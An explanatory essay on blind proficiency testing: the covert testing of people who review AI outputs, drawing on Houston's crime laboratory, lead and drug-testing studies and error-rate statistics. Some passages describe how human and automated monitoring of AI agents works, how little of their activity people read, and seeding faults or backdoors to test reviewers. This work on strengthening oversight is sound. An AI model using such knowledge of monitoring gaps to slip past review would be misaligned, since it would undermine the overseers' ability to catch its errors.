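# Blind proficiency testing for the people who oversee and label AI outputs

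## What blind proficiency testing is and whom it would test

Blind proficiency testing measures how accurately people do their ordinary work without telling them which piece of work is the test. Suppose an engineer spends a day reviewing two hundred code changes written by an AI system. Nearly all of them are fine, but the engineer's employer has deliberately planted a fault in one. If the engineer approves that change, the employer learns of a mistake that the approval records would never have shown, and can pull the change before anyone runs it.

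Some crime laboratories give their analysts blind proficiency tests. Whether the people who check AI systems should be tested the same way is a newer question, and the answer depends partly on what their work involves.

### Tests, answers and blinding

A proficiency test checks how accurately a person or laboratory does its ordinary work. It uses known-answer cases, whose correct answers the tester knows before handing them over. The correct answer, called the ground truth, must come from how the case was made or from independent proof, not from majority opinion.

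A test's error rate can depend heavily on whether answers are scored against ground truth or against the most common response. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 test from Collaborative Testing Services, which sells proficiency tests to crime laboratories. Firearms examiners received a bullet from a known gun and had to decide which of four other bullets the same gun had fired. It had fired none of them. One of the four was easy to eliminate. On the other three, about 19% of the answers were false matches and nearly half were "inconclusive". The firm accepted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common response. There was some excuse for this, since certain test kits apparently held bullets too poorly marked to support any verdict. But scoring strictly by ground truth would have counted about two thirds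 of the answers on those three bullets as wrong, compared with a fifth under the firm's method.

The examiners knew that they were taking a test, which makes it a declared test (forensic scientists also say "open"). A blind test is disguised as ordinary work. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (2020) reports that most forensic laboratories rely entirely on declared tests. It also describes the advantages of blind tests, which have to resemble real cases, can test the whole laboratory from the intake desk onwards, and give the examiner no reason to behave differently. Houston's crime laboratory runs blind tests alongside the declared ones that its accreditation requires, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2019).

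Two other practices have names similar to blind proficiency testing. Blinding an analyst means withholding facts the analyst does not need, such as a suspect's confession. It protects real cases from bias but does not measure how well the analyst performs. *Realistically Testing Forensic Laboratory Performance in Houston* (2016), a blog post on forensic science and the law, had to distinguish this from blind testing because the laboratory's announcement had confused the two. Blind second review hides the first reviewer's answer from the second, so that the second cannot simply defer to it. This is a sensible precaution, but two reviewers who agree on a real case may both be wrong, and there is no answer key to check them against, as there is in a blind proficiency test.

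### Overseers, raters and red-teamers

An overseer reviews an AI system's outputs or actions and can reject, correct or stop them. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of people as fit for the job: domain experts such as doctors and judges, who can tell whether a particular output is sound, and people trained to spot AI failures, who may know little about medicine or law.

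The overseer is often someone who used to do the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check the marks that an OpenAI model had given to student answers. Each participant got 82 answers, a sample solution and 20 minutes, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective.

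Work of this kind is fairly easy to test. The tester takes a correctly marked answer, changes the mark, and sees whether the overseer changes it back. Except for borderline answers, the sample solution shows which mark is correct. A tester can plant a backdoor in a code change in much the same way. Oversight of agents, AI systems that carry out long chains of actions by themselves, is harder to test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people therefore have to supervise them while they run. A tester would then have to fake a whole run of plausible actions with something wrong in the middle, which takes more work than faking one bad output and is probably easier to recognise as a fake.

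A rater labels, scores or compares AI outputs, often to produce data for training or evaluating a model. Raters are the easiest people to test covertly because they do thousands of short, similar tasks, so an added item with a known answer, called a gold question, will not stand out. Gold questions are harder to write when the task is to pick the more helpful of two replies, because that is mostly not a matter of fact, unlike whether a reply gets a sum right. To have a provable answer, the tester has to make one reply so bad that anyone would notice.

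So testers of raters tend to fall back on what the majority or a panel of experts said. Scoring by consensus can be reasonable. Scurich and Albright allow it for art appraisal and figure skating, which lack objective standards, and much AI rating is more like judging skaters than matching bullets. But a rater who notices something everyone else missed loses marks for it. Such a test measures conformity, which may be what the developer wants, but it should not be called a test of accuracy.

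Red-teamers search an AI system for flaws, or for ways to make it misbehave, before others find them. The term comes from IT security, where, as Ditz and colleagues explain, a red team is an independent group that attacks an organisation's systems using any method a real attacker might. Red-teamers do not judge a series of cases. When one reports a flaw, a demonstration usually settles whether it is real, but nobody can say what share of the flaws the red-teamer found, because there is no complete list. A tester can plant a flaw, and failing to find it is a real miss, but the result is little guide to how well the red-teamer finds other kinds. Keeping the test secret also makes less difference for red-teamers, because they already assume the system has flaws, whereas an overseer on the two-hundredth approval of the day has mostly stopped expecting any.

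### How much is left for people to review

Testing human reviewers is worthwhile only if they still review something, as they do in software development. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, finds that AI is taking over some components of AI research while humans remain involved.

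If anything, reviewing has become the slow part. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later. After AI agents arrived, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. This suggests that reviewers are doing their job, but it is less clear how well anyone can review code that nobody fully knows. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team has its AI write roughly 90% of the code, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it.

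*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses the companies' own reports to estimate how much of their AI agents' internal activity people review for safety. Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts of agent activity, about 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of those. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which a person reads one in a million or fewer. For OpenAI's coding agents, the report puts the share that reaches review at 0.001% to 0.01%. These are inferences by Apollo Research, the evaluation group that published the report. The Anthropic figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform, and none of the estimates include ordinary code review.

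At fifty transcripts a week, five planted ones would take up about a tenth of all the human reading. It also matters where the tester plants them. Pistillo and colleagues want to place flaws across all agent activity and count how many get past both the monitors and the people. That is the right number for a regulator who cares about the system as a whole, but it is a weak measure of the people, since most planted flaws would never reach them. To learn how good the readers are, the tester has to put flaws in the fifty transcripts they read.

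### What agreement with the AI can hide

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 10 of them are wrong. The prevalence, the share of cases that contain what the reviewer is looking for, is then 1%. A miss is a wrong output that the reviewer passes as correct, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer marks as wrong. Now suppose three reviewers each check all 1,000 outputs.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer | Rubber stamp |
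|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught (of 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms (of 990 correct outputs) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agreement with the AI | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Verdicts that are right | 100% | 98% | 99% |

Suppose 10 of an AI's 1,000 outputs contain errors. A careful reviewer rejects those 10, while a careless reviewer misses them all and rejects 10 good outputs instead. Both agree with the AI 990 times. A reviewer who approves every output, even without reading any, gets 99% of verdicts right, compared with 98% for the careless reviewer.

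*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, suggests a quick check that compares how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. Someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, regardless of the documented process. But the check can't detect a careless reviewer whose override rate matches the machine's error rate, for example at 1%. The paper also proposes measuring the share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers catch, which would identify the careless reviewer too.

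Planting 20 errors among the 1,000 outputs is enough to show that a reviewer who catches none is doing badly, but it gives only a rough estimate of a better reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer catches 18, the measured rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. The planted errors also raise the prevalence of errors from 1% to almost 3%, so the test doesn't quite match the reviewer's ordinary work. Planted errors measure only misses. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers by putting 100 errors into ten psychology papers, acknowledges that its method cannot count false alarms. To count those, the tester also needs outputs that are known to be right.

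### The argument for testing covertly

The case for putting AI reviewers through blind tests rests on three premises:

1. Declared tests overstate how accurate people are.
2. Blind tests measure everyday accuracy better.
3. AI oversight resembles the fields where this was shown.

People often run these together, and they can come apart.

The usual view in forensic science is that declared tests make examiners look better than they are. *Blind testing in firearms*, a paper on Houston's programme, gives the standard reasons: the tests are too easy, they come with packaging and paperwork that no real case has, and people behave differently when they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). Error rates on Collaborative Testing Services' firearms tests are generally 1% or less, and Scurich and Albright note that the firm's president has admitted to commercial pressure to make proficiency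 tests easier. But declared tests aren't always easy. Examiners did badly on the 2023 bullet test, which was declared. Knowing about the test may even have hurt some of them, who assumed there had to be a match somewhere and guessed. An AI reviewer who knows that a batch is a test will look for the planted errors, and will presumably find more of them while raising more false alarms. A declared test could therefore overstate both how many errors reviewers normally catch and how often they raise false alarms.

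In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind proficiency testing as a more precise test of a worker's accuracy. Blind tests have this advantage only if people don't recognise them as tests. The share of blind cases that people do recognise is called the discovery rate, and a blind test that everybody recognises is no better than a declared one. The cases also have to be about as hard as real ones, because a blind test full of crude errors would overstate people's accuracy as much as a declared test would. Such cases are not easy to make. The first errors planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* were so basic that AI models dealt with them at once, and getting subtler ones meant deleting key passages as well as inserting mistakes.

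The least supported premise is that overseeing AI resembles the work where blind testing is already used. Pistillo and colleagues point to airport screening and clinical laboratories as precedents for seeding flaws, and there are real similarities. Firearms examiners in the United States even review suggestions from a national database, much as a person might review an AI's suggestion. The database proposes links between pieces of ballistic evidence, and its output carries a notice that a trained examiner must confirm the lead. But an AI output often comes with a fluent explanation, which a bullet does not, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. AI systems also change every few months, and their mistakes change with them, so planted errors would go out of date much faster than test bullets.

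Testing reviewers is still worthwhile, and even a declared test would be a start. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently, and it calls for explicit tests of reviewing power. Apollo Research has seeded failures into real agent transcripts to see what the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test like this for the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic says it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

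## Houston's crime laboratory, where analysts are tested without knowing it

The Houston police used to run the city's crime laboratory, which became notorious for its failures. In April 2014, the city replaced it with the Houston Forensic Science Center, a separate public corporation whose board is appointed by the mayor. According to the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), this structure follows the National Academy of Sciences' advice that crime laboratories should be independent of police and prosecutors.

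Blind testing began in September 2015 with blood samples. The analysts already took a declared test every year, and official policy was to handle it like any other case. Lori Wilson, the laboratory's quality director, doubted that people did. "When you're being tested you're likely to be hypersensitive," she said in the announcement by the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015). Over the next three years the laboratory extended blind testing to drugs, firearms, fingerprints, DNA, phones and video. Its analysts know the programme exists, but not which cases are fake.

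### How a fake case gets in

To test how the laboratory handles DNA from a burglary, a member of its Quality Division first invents the crime. According to Hundl and colleagues, the tester takes a suspect's name and date of birth from a website that generates fake names, picks a Houston address from an online map, and chooses an offence date shortly before the evidence will arrive. But the tester takes a real case number from the police records system, at about the time of the supposed burglary.

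Next the tester takes saliva from a colleague who has volunteered it and puts it on a tool that a burglar might have used, working under a fume hood to keep other people's DNA off it. The tester then packages the tool as a Houston police officer would, enters it in the police evidence system and takes it to the police property room, where it receives a barcode and joins the real evidence.

The tool stays there until somebody asks for an analysis. Analysts can see who made the request, so the Quality Division files it in the name of one of several police officers who have agreed to this. The division tells the officer afterwards, in case an analyst calls with a question about the supposed burglary.

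From then on, the laboratory handles the tool like any other evidence. Its computer system hides from everyone outside the Quality Division that the case is a test, and the case goes to a randomly chosen analyst. For drugs and fingerprints, supervisors usually spread the tests out instead, to avoid giving one examiner the same invented person repeatedly or two neighbours the same powder. When the analyst reports, the Quality Division compares the result with the known answer, and the laboratory passes if the DNA profile matches the volunteer's. The division does no casework and reports directly to senior management.

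Fake evidence can cause trouble if it leaves the test. The laboratory compares unknown DNA profiles with an internal list of staff and purchased samples, partly to keep test profiles out of CODIS, the national DNA database. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2025) nevertheless record that Houston had accidentally uploaded two test profiles to CODIS. The commission accepted the laboratory's corrections and took no further action. In software, it would be worse if a reviewer approved a backdoor planted as a test and a colleague then shipped it.

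### 901 tests and 51 discoveries

The Quality Division submitted 973 cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018. By then the laboratory had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and analysts had recognised 51 as tests.

Forty of the 901 tests don't really belong in the count, because the examiners knew when they were doing one. These were blind verifications, Houston's name for blind second reviews of firearms evidence. Excluding them leaves 861 blind tests and a discovery rate of 5.9%.

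| Section | Blind tests completed | Discovered | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Fingerprint processing (making prints visible) | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Phones, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 861 | 51 | 5.9% |

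The drug tests were the easiest to recognise when the Quality Division submitted more than a few. At first the division used reference drugs from a commercial supplier, which did not look like the Houston street drugs the analysts knew well. Once, two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same sample at the same time and noticed that their readings were almost identical. The division later switched to drugs that the police had seized and were about to destroy.

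Analysts often recognized the tests from the paperwork, even when the evidence itself was convincing. Some forms looked too neat to have been filled in by a police officer, so the Quality Division's staff began writing more messily or with their nondominant hand. In one batch, several blood kits had consecutive case numbers. A fingerprint examiner saw the Quality Division on the list of people who had handled an item.

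Some of the evidence also gave analysts reason to suspect a test. They noticed fired bullets that looked "too clean", fingerprints that were "too good", and a crowbar with prints where nobody using it would put their hands. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own reference collection. Another correctly guessed that she was working on a test because the gun she was test-firing "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

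People who oversee AI will probably look for similar signs that a fault was planted. An engineer might well recognize a fake code change by its author, timestamp or attached ticket before finding anything odd in the code.

Houston's laboratory encourages analysts to guess which cases are tests. An analyst who correctly calls a case a test gets a Starbucks gift card, one who is wrong pays $1, and both have to give reasons. If the card is worth $10, an analyst comes out ahead on average by guessing whenever the chance of being right is better than one in eleven. If one case in twenty is a test, guessing at random loses money on average, but a clue that doubles the odds is just enough to make a guess worthwhile. The Quality Division should therefore hear about fairly weak suspicions, which it needs to make its test cases more convincing.

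However, Hundl and colleagues write that the gift card made analysts hyperaware of the programme, and an analyst who examines every form for signs of forgery is not quite doing ordinary work. The extra attention could help real defendants if it extends to the evidence, but it means Houston is measuring the accuracy of people who are on the lookout for tests. The discovery rate is also a minimum, since it leaves out anyone who suspected a test and kept quiet.

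### What the programme costs

By 2018 the laboratory was aiming to submit blind tests equal to 5% of the average number of cases each section had completed per month in the previous year. The target was 30 tests a month in seized drugs, 14 in toxicology, 10 each in DNA and fingerprint comparison, and one in firearms.

Supplies for the 2018 tests cost about $30,000. Nearly $29,000 of this went to blood tubes with known alcohol concentrations, and about $1,100 to everything else. The firearms tests needed no new supplies, since the laboratory could use guns from its own collection or guns the police were going to destroy. For comparison, the declared tests the laboratory bought that year cost about $28,000.

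Labour is the larger expense. Five people in the Quality Division worked on the programme, though one did most of the work, and Hundl and colleagues conclude that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff. They leave personnel out of their costs, reasoning that accreditation requires the laboratory to check its staff's competence anyway. This seems a bit generous, because the laboratory still buys the declared tests that accreditation requires. At the full target, analysts would also spend nearly a twentieth of their time on fabricated cases, which would delay real ones.

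The programme also depends on favours from the police, who supply the case numbers, the property room, the officers' names and much of the evidence. A laboratory without that help could not copy Houston's methods, however much money it had. A company could test its own code reviewers more easily, because it already controls the systems that send them work.

### Mistakes in cases that passed

The blind tests revealed several problems unrelated to analysts' ability to identify drugs. Police officers who submit drugs can also request fingerprint work by ticking a box on the form. In one test the supervisor missed the tick, and so did the analyst, who was supposed to check that the supervisor had seen it. The analyst went ahead with the drug analysis, which voided the fingerprint request. The laboratory has since added a third check, by the technicians who deliver the evidence.

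In another test, an analyst copied text messages from a phone by hand and captured only part of them because of how the phone displayed them. The laboratory rewrote its instructions. Both of these cases were among the 901 satisfactory ones, although in a real case the missing messages could have contained a defendant's alibi.

The Quality Division made mistakes too. It contaminated a sample of cocaine with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. On another occasion the division resubmitted a cigarette dipped in the drug PCP, and the analyst found no PCP. A supervisor reanalysed the samples, and the laboratory's explanation was that too little of the drug was left to detect.

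Both explanations are plausible. But a laboratory has much more reason to look for a faulty test when its analyst disagrees with the answer key than when the two agree. Over many tests, this will tend to remove errors from the record. Anyone planting errors in AI outputs will face the same temptation, since they can always decide afterwards that a planted error was too obscure to count.

To make the fakes convincing, the Quality Division had to imitate the mistakes that police officers make when they package and label evidence. It had to do this so often that Hundl and colleagues concluded such mistakes happen far too frequently.

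### Bullets that nobody could rule out

Firearms examiners compare two bullets, or two cartridge cases, under a microscope and decide whether the same gun fired both. They can answer "identification" (the same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". *Blind testing in firearms* reports on 51 blind cases between December 2015 and June 2021. These led to 570 determinations, because a single case could contain up to 41 items and examiners compared many pairs. No determination was unsatisfactory. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun.

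However, they very often answered "inconclusive." The paper's abstract gives an inconclusive rate of 40.3% for comparisons whose true answer was identification or elimination, which is slightly too low. That figure comes from 225 inconclusive answers out of 558, but 29 of the 558 were items too poor to compare, for which neither answer was right. Without them, the rate is 225 out of 529, or 42.5%.

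The other 12 determinations were excluded because the testers no longer knew the correct answer. They normally mark test bullets with ultraviolet ink that examiners cannot see, but on these bullets the ink had rubbed off or had never been applied.

The examiners called 31% of comparisons inconclusive when the two items came from the same gun, and 74% when they came from different guns. Bullets were especially hard. In 72 comparisons of bullets from different guns, the examiners ruled out a common source only 13 times, always because of class characteristics, the features that a manufacturer gives to a whole model, such as the number of grooves in the barrel. They never ruled one out from the finer marks that an individual gun leaves. This is bad for an innocent person who owns the same model of gun as the killer, because an inconclusive result does not clear them.

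The laboratory tried to make the tests hard. It used Glocks, which are known for marking bullets poorly, and pairs of guns of the same class, so the inconclusive rate in real casework may well be lower. Some bullets carry too little information for a conclusion, and examiners who had to choose between a match and a non-match would make more errors. Forensic scientists still disagree about whether an inconclusive answer should ever count as an error.

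The laboratory also scores the answer that two examiners agree on, not the first examiner's answer. In one case the first examiner called a comparison of two bullets inconclusive, while the second correctly identified them as coming from the same gun. They talked it over and settled on inconclusive because the bullets were so distorted, and the case passed. This is a sensible way to test a laboratory whose reports always need two signatures, but it would be a poor test of an overseer who approves an AI's work alone.

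### Fingerprints that the computer did not find

The fingerprint tests show how much can depend on the software an examiner uses. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021), from the forensic statistics research centre CSAFE, summarises a study by Brett Gardner, Maddisen Neuman and Sharon Kelley. Over two years, the laboratory put 376 prints into 144 blind cases. Examiners decided whether each print was good enough to search, ran those that were through a fingerprint database, and looked for a match among the candidates the software returned.

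The examiners never named the wrong person. When the software listed the right person as a candidate, they overlooked that person only twice. Yet they found no match for 41% of the prints, even though the person who left them was in the database. Nearly all of those failures therefore came from the search. It placed the right person among the top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time, while the researchers had expected 53.4% based on the quality of the prints. The clearest prints were more than twice as likely as the worst to lead to a correct conclusion.

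Houston's scoring rules pass an examiner who finds no match when the right person is not on the computer's candidate list. This is fair, because an examiner cannot recognise someone the computer never shows. But the 41% would matter more to a burglary victim. People who read only the AI transcripts that an automated monitor has flagged are in much the same position as these examiners.

### What a record without errors proves

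Making no errors in 901 cases suggests that a laboratory's error rate is low. How low depends on how many errors a laboratory could average over that many cases and still, by luck, make none.

Suppose that a laboratory gets each case wrong with probability p, and that the cases are independent. The chance of getting all n cases right is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

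(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there are no errors in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

For 901 cases the limit is 0.33%, or one error in 300. For the 25 firearms cases it is 12% (11.3% exactly, since the approximation is less accurate for small n). A firearms section that got one case in ten wrong would still have a 7% chance of getting 25 in a row right.

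The pooled figure is not very useful because about three quarters of the 901 cases were blood and drugs, where instruments do much of the measuring. Success there is weak evidence of how well someone compares bullets. By June 2021 the firearms section had 51 cases without an unsatisfactory result, which lowers the upper limit on its error rate to about 6%. Getting to 1% would take 300 such cases, or 25 years at one a month. In AI oversight, planted errors in text or code are much easier to produce than fired bullets. A company that planted ten a week could reach 300 in seven months, though it would have to start again if the AI's mistakes changed in the meantime.

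The upper limit on an error rate also depends on how many of the tests could have detected that kind of error. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) reports 317 blind tests, of which 228 contained alcohol and 89 did not. The laboratory found no alcohol in any of the 89. Only those 89 could have caught the laboratory finding alcohol in a sober person's blood, so the upper limit for that error is 3.4%, not the 0.9% that all 317 would suggest. Eight analysts shared the 317 tests, about 40 each, which leaves an upper limit of around 7.5% for a typical analyst.

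All of these limits depend on the laboratory counting every error. In the tests by Moral and colleagues, a blood sample passed if the result was within the measurement uncertainty, about 9%, of the target. Some samples had a target of 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for driving in Texas. Their results ranged from 0.073 to 0.078, so all were below the limit. The tolerance is a normal part of chemical measurement, and the discrepancy favours the driver. But these samples might have scored quite differently on a test of whether the driver was over or under the limit.

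A single disputed result can also noticeably change the estimated error rate. If the PCP cigarette counts as a miss, the seized drugs section has one error in 284 cases instead of none, and the upper limit on its error rate rises from about 1.1% to 1.7%.

The firearms section's own managers make the test evidence, decide what answer to expect and review the results, so tester and tested are less separate than in the burglary example. The DNA tests up to 2018 used material from one person at a time, although mixtures of several people's DNA are harder to interpret. The laboratory also benefits from doing well, because a clean record is useful in court. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *HFSC Quality Manual* (2025) lists "bolster analyst testimony" among the purposes of blind testing. Peter Stout, the laboratory's president, co-wrote the papers on the overall programme, the firearms tests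 and the blood tests.

Houston's record would be more convincing if outsiders set and scored some of the cases, though none of this suggests that the laboratory rigs its tests. A laboratory that wanted flattering results would probably not have chosen Glocks. Outside testing would also make an AI company's results more convincing when it reports how well its own reviewers did on errors it planted.

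### The programme since 2021

Houston still runs the programme, but on a smaller scale than it planned in 2018. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), a collection of board papers, reports 350 submissions in 2024 and about 362 in 2025, of which 41 were blind verifications. The monthly targets for all sections added up to 71 in 2018 and 29 by the end of 2025. Toxicology's target had barely changed, at 13, while the target for seized drugs had fallen from 30 to 6. The 2025 chart shows how many tests the laboratory submitted and analysed, but not how many it got right.

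The Quality Division submitted 12 blind tests to the firearms section in 2025, and the section analysed one. The others were presumably waiting in the queue with real cases. This is realistic and gives management some information about the queue, but it makes the programme nearly useless for measuring the examiners, because at one case a year it would take 300 years to reach the 300 cases needed for a 1% limit.

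Other laboratories are interested in blind testing. Neuman (2023), in *Blind Testing and Blind Verification in Firearms*, offered a workshop for laboratories that wanted to start similar programmes, and in 2024 a policing agency for Australia and New Zealand asked Houston's quality staff for a presentation. Laboratories that have adopted blind testing are harder to find. *Blind testing in firearms* noted in 2022 that few had introduced it and published the results.

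Colorado's state investigators visited Houston in early 2025 to learn about the programme, after allegations of data manipulation in their own laboratory. Miller (2026) reports in *Colorado crime analyst sentenced to 10 years for manipulating DNA* that the tampering led courts to overturn convictions and reduce sentences. Blind tests might deter an analyst from tampering, since any case could be a test. But Houston mainly compares the reported answer with the expected one, so it would catch tampering only if the answer changed. Somebody would also have to check the underlying data to catch the rest.

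## Laboratories and doctors tested both openly and covertly

Houston's analysts did well on their blind tests, but that does not show whether people score higher when they know they are being tested. Measuring that requires giving the same people comparable cases, some openly and some in disguise, and comparing the scores. Researchers have done this with laboratories, using samples of blood, dust, paint and urine, and have done something fairly close to it with doctors.

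### The same blood, sent twice

The best comparison concerns lead in blood. In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) used up to 72 pools of blood from the state laboratories of New York and Wisconsin, which run proficiency tests. Up to 42 certified clinical laboratories received portions of the same pools both as a declared test and disguised as specimens from ordinary patients. The blood was identical, so neither version of the test was harder.

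A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre of the target, or within 10% when the level was high. By that standard, the laboratories got 4.5% of the declared samples and 17.7% of the blind ones wrong.

The gap varied between laboratories. In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on the blind samples, and seven scored below the 80% pass mark on them while passing the declared test. Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of laboratories make a special effort on declared samples, but that the difference is clinically insignificant in most cases. That may well be true for patients, since a reading slightly outside the limits would often lead to the same treatment. But a regulator would have seen only the declared results and passed all seven laboratories.

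The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got a similar result with lead in household dust and paint. EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a pilot in which twelve clients of accredited laboratories slipped test samples in with the next real samples they submitted. The laboratories had already analysed samples from the same batches in a declared round, mostly about a month before the blind testing began, and all had passed. In the blind test, 29 results (about 11%) fell outside the limits used in the declared round.

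Luck might explain the clean declared round on its own, but the blood results are much too numerous for luck to explain them as well. Each laboratory had analysed only one sample of each type, which gives roughly 30 declared results to compare with the blind ones. If the true error rate was 11% throughout, the chance of 30 acceptable results in a row is 0.89³⁰, or about 3%. The real chance was probably higher, because this calculation treats the results as independent, and a badly calibrated instrument can spoil everything a laboratory measures that day.

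Some of the most extreme results in the EPA pilot came from laboratories that had reported invalid lead amounts. EPA analysed the data both with and without these results, reasoning that a client would have acted on the reported number regardless of what caused the mistake. Similarly, if an engineer spots a fault in an AI's code but clicks "approve" on the wrong change, the mistaken approval still takes effect.

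### A crime laboratory study that was about urine

Forensic scientists' favourite evidence that declared tests overstate performance is "a national proficiency study conducted in 1977", cited by Hundl and colleagues. Laboratories received both declared samples and blind ones that resembled routine submissions, and they made more misses and more false alarms on the blind samples.

*Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*, which LaMotte, Guerrant and two colleagues published in a public health journal, covers laboratories that test urine for drugs. The paper citing it here is about a crime laboratory, so readers could assume that the study tested crime laboratories too. The finding is still relevant, but it concerns chemistry, and we can infer little from it about people who compare bullets or fingerprints by eye.

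In the 1970s, a national project supported by the Forensic Sciences Foundation openly tested American crime laboratories. In June 1975, for example, it mailed a white powder in a glassine envelope to 233 laboratories and told them to handle it like similar evidence. Houston's analysts received much the same instruction forty years later, and their own quality director doubted that they followed it.

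*Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985), a later study of urine testing, found much worse results. It tested 13 laboratories that served methadone clinics, using samples disguised as patients' urine. The best laboratory missed barbiturates in 11% of the samples that contained them, and the worst missed them in 94%. One laboratory reported methadone in 66% of the samples that had none. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories take greater care with samples they know to be tests. Drug testing has improved a great deal since then, so these figures don't show today's error rates, though the temptation to take more care over a test has probably changed less.

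### What people do differently when they know

CDC (2007), a report for the US public health agency, describes what "greater care" can involve. By the 1980s there were stories that some clinical laboratories analysed each test sample several times and reported the average, some gave every test sample to their best analyst, and a few compared answers with other laboratories before sending them in. A law passed in 1988 led to a ban on these practices, and laboratories must now treat test samples like patients' samples. Parsons and colleagues scored their laboratories by standards that came out of the same law and still found a fourfold gap, so the ban had apparently not solved the problem.

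Averaging alone can make large errors much less common. Suppose a laboratory's readings of a blood sample are right on average but have a standard deviation of 3 micrograms per decilitre. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single reading will miss the true value by more than 4 micrograms per decilitre about 18% of the time. The average of n readings has a standard deviation of 3/√n, so errors of that size become rarer as n grows.

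| Readings averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Share outside the limit of ±4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 18% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 6% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2% |

The standard deviation of 3 is an assumption, chosen so that a single reading fails about as often as the blind samples did. Under that assumption, averaging two or three readings of each open test sample would be enough to produce the whole gap between 17.7% and 4.5%. The gap could therefore have arisen without anyone being careless with patients' blood, if laboratories took only one reading of each patient's sample, though this does not prove that they worked this way.

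Averaging helps only with random errors, such as those of an engineer who knows what a backdoor looks like but was skimming the code. It does not correct an instrument that always reads too high, or help an engineer who does not know what a backdoor looks like and reads the same code three times.

People taking a declared test also often know what to look for. In most chemistry tests, the laboratory learns in advance which substance it has to measure, so it can clean the glassware, tune the instruments and prepare fresh standards for that substance. Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage from a declared test in *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*. They sent 14 veterinary laboratories a description of a herd in which several calves had died, an image of diseased brain tissue, and samples of liver and brain. The laboratories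 had to suggest three possible causes and then choose what to test for.

Thirteen of the 14 laboratories correctly diagnosed lead poisoning. The other had reasoned correctly up to the lead measurement, which it sent to an outside laboratory. That laboratory reported 0.24 micrograms per gram, when the liver contained about 16. A test of lead measurement alone would also have revealed this error, but it could not have shown that the other 13 knew to look for lead.

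This can be copied fairly easily for people who oversee AI. Finding a backdoor that the tester has said is there is much easier than a reviewer's actual job. Asking the reviewer to approve or reject a change, without hinting at what might be wrong, is closer to the real work, even if the reviewer knows it is a test.

A declared test can also be harder than ordinary work. The CDC report mentions that some test samples arrive freeze-dried, so staff can make mistakes reconstituting them, and that staff have to copy results onto special forms. A laboratory can fail because somebody wrote the wrong number on a form that it never uses for patients. Some apparently poor performance on declared tests is therefore caused by the test procedure.

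Secrecy deals with some of the differences between a declared test and ordinary work, but not with all of them.

| Why the declared score may be too high | Does a blind test fix it? | Is there a fix without secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| People take extra care | Yes, unless they recognise the test | Partly, if the test lasts long enough |
| They repeat the work and average | Yes | A ban, if somebody checks the records |
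| The best person does it | Yes, if cases reach people in the usual way | The tester picks who takes the test |
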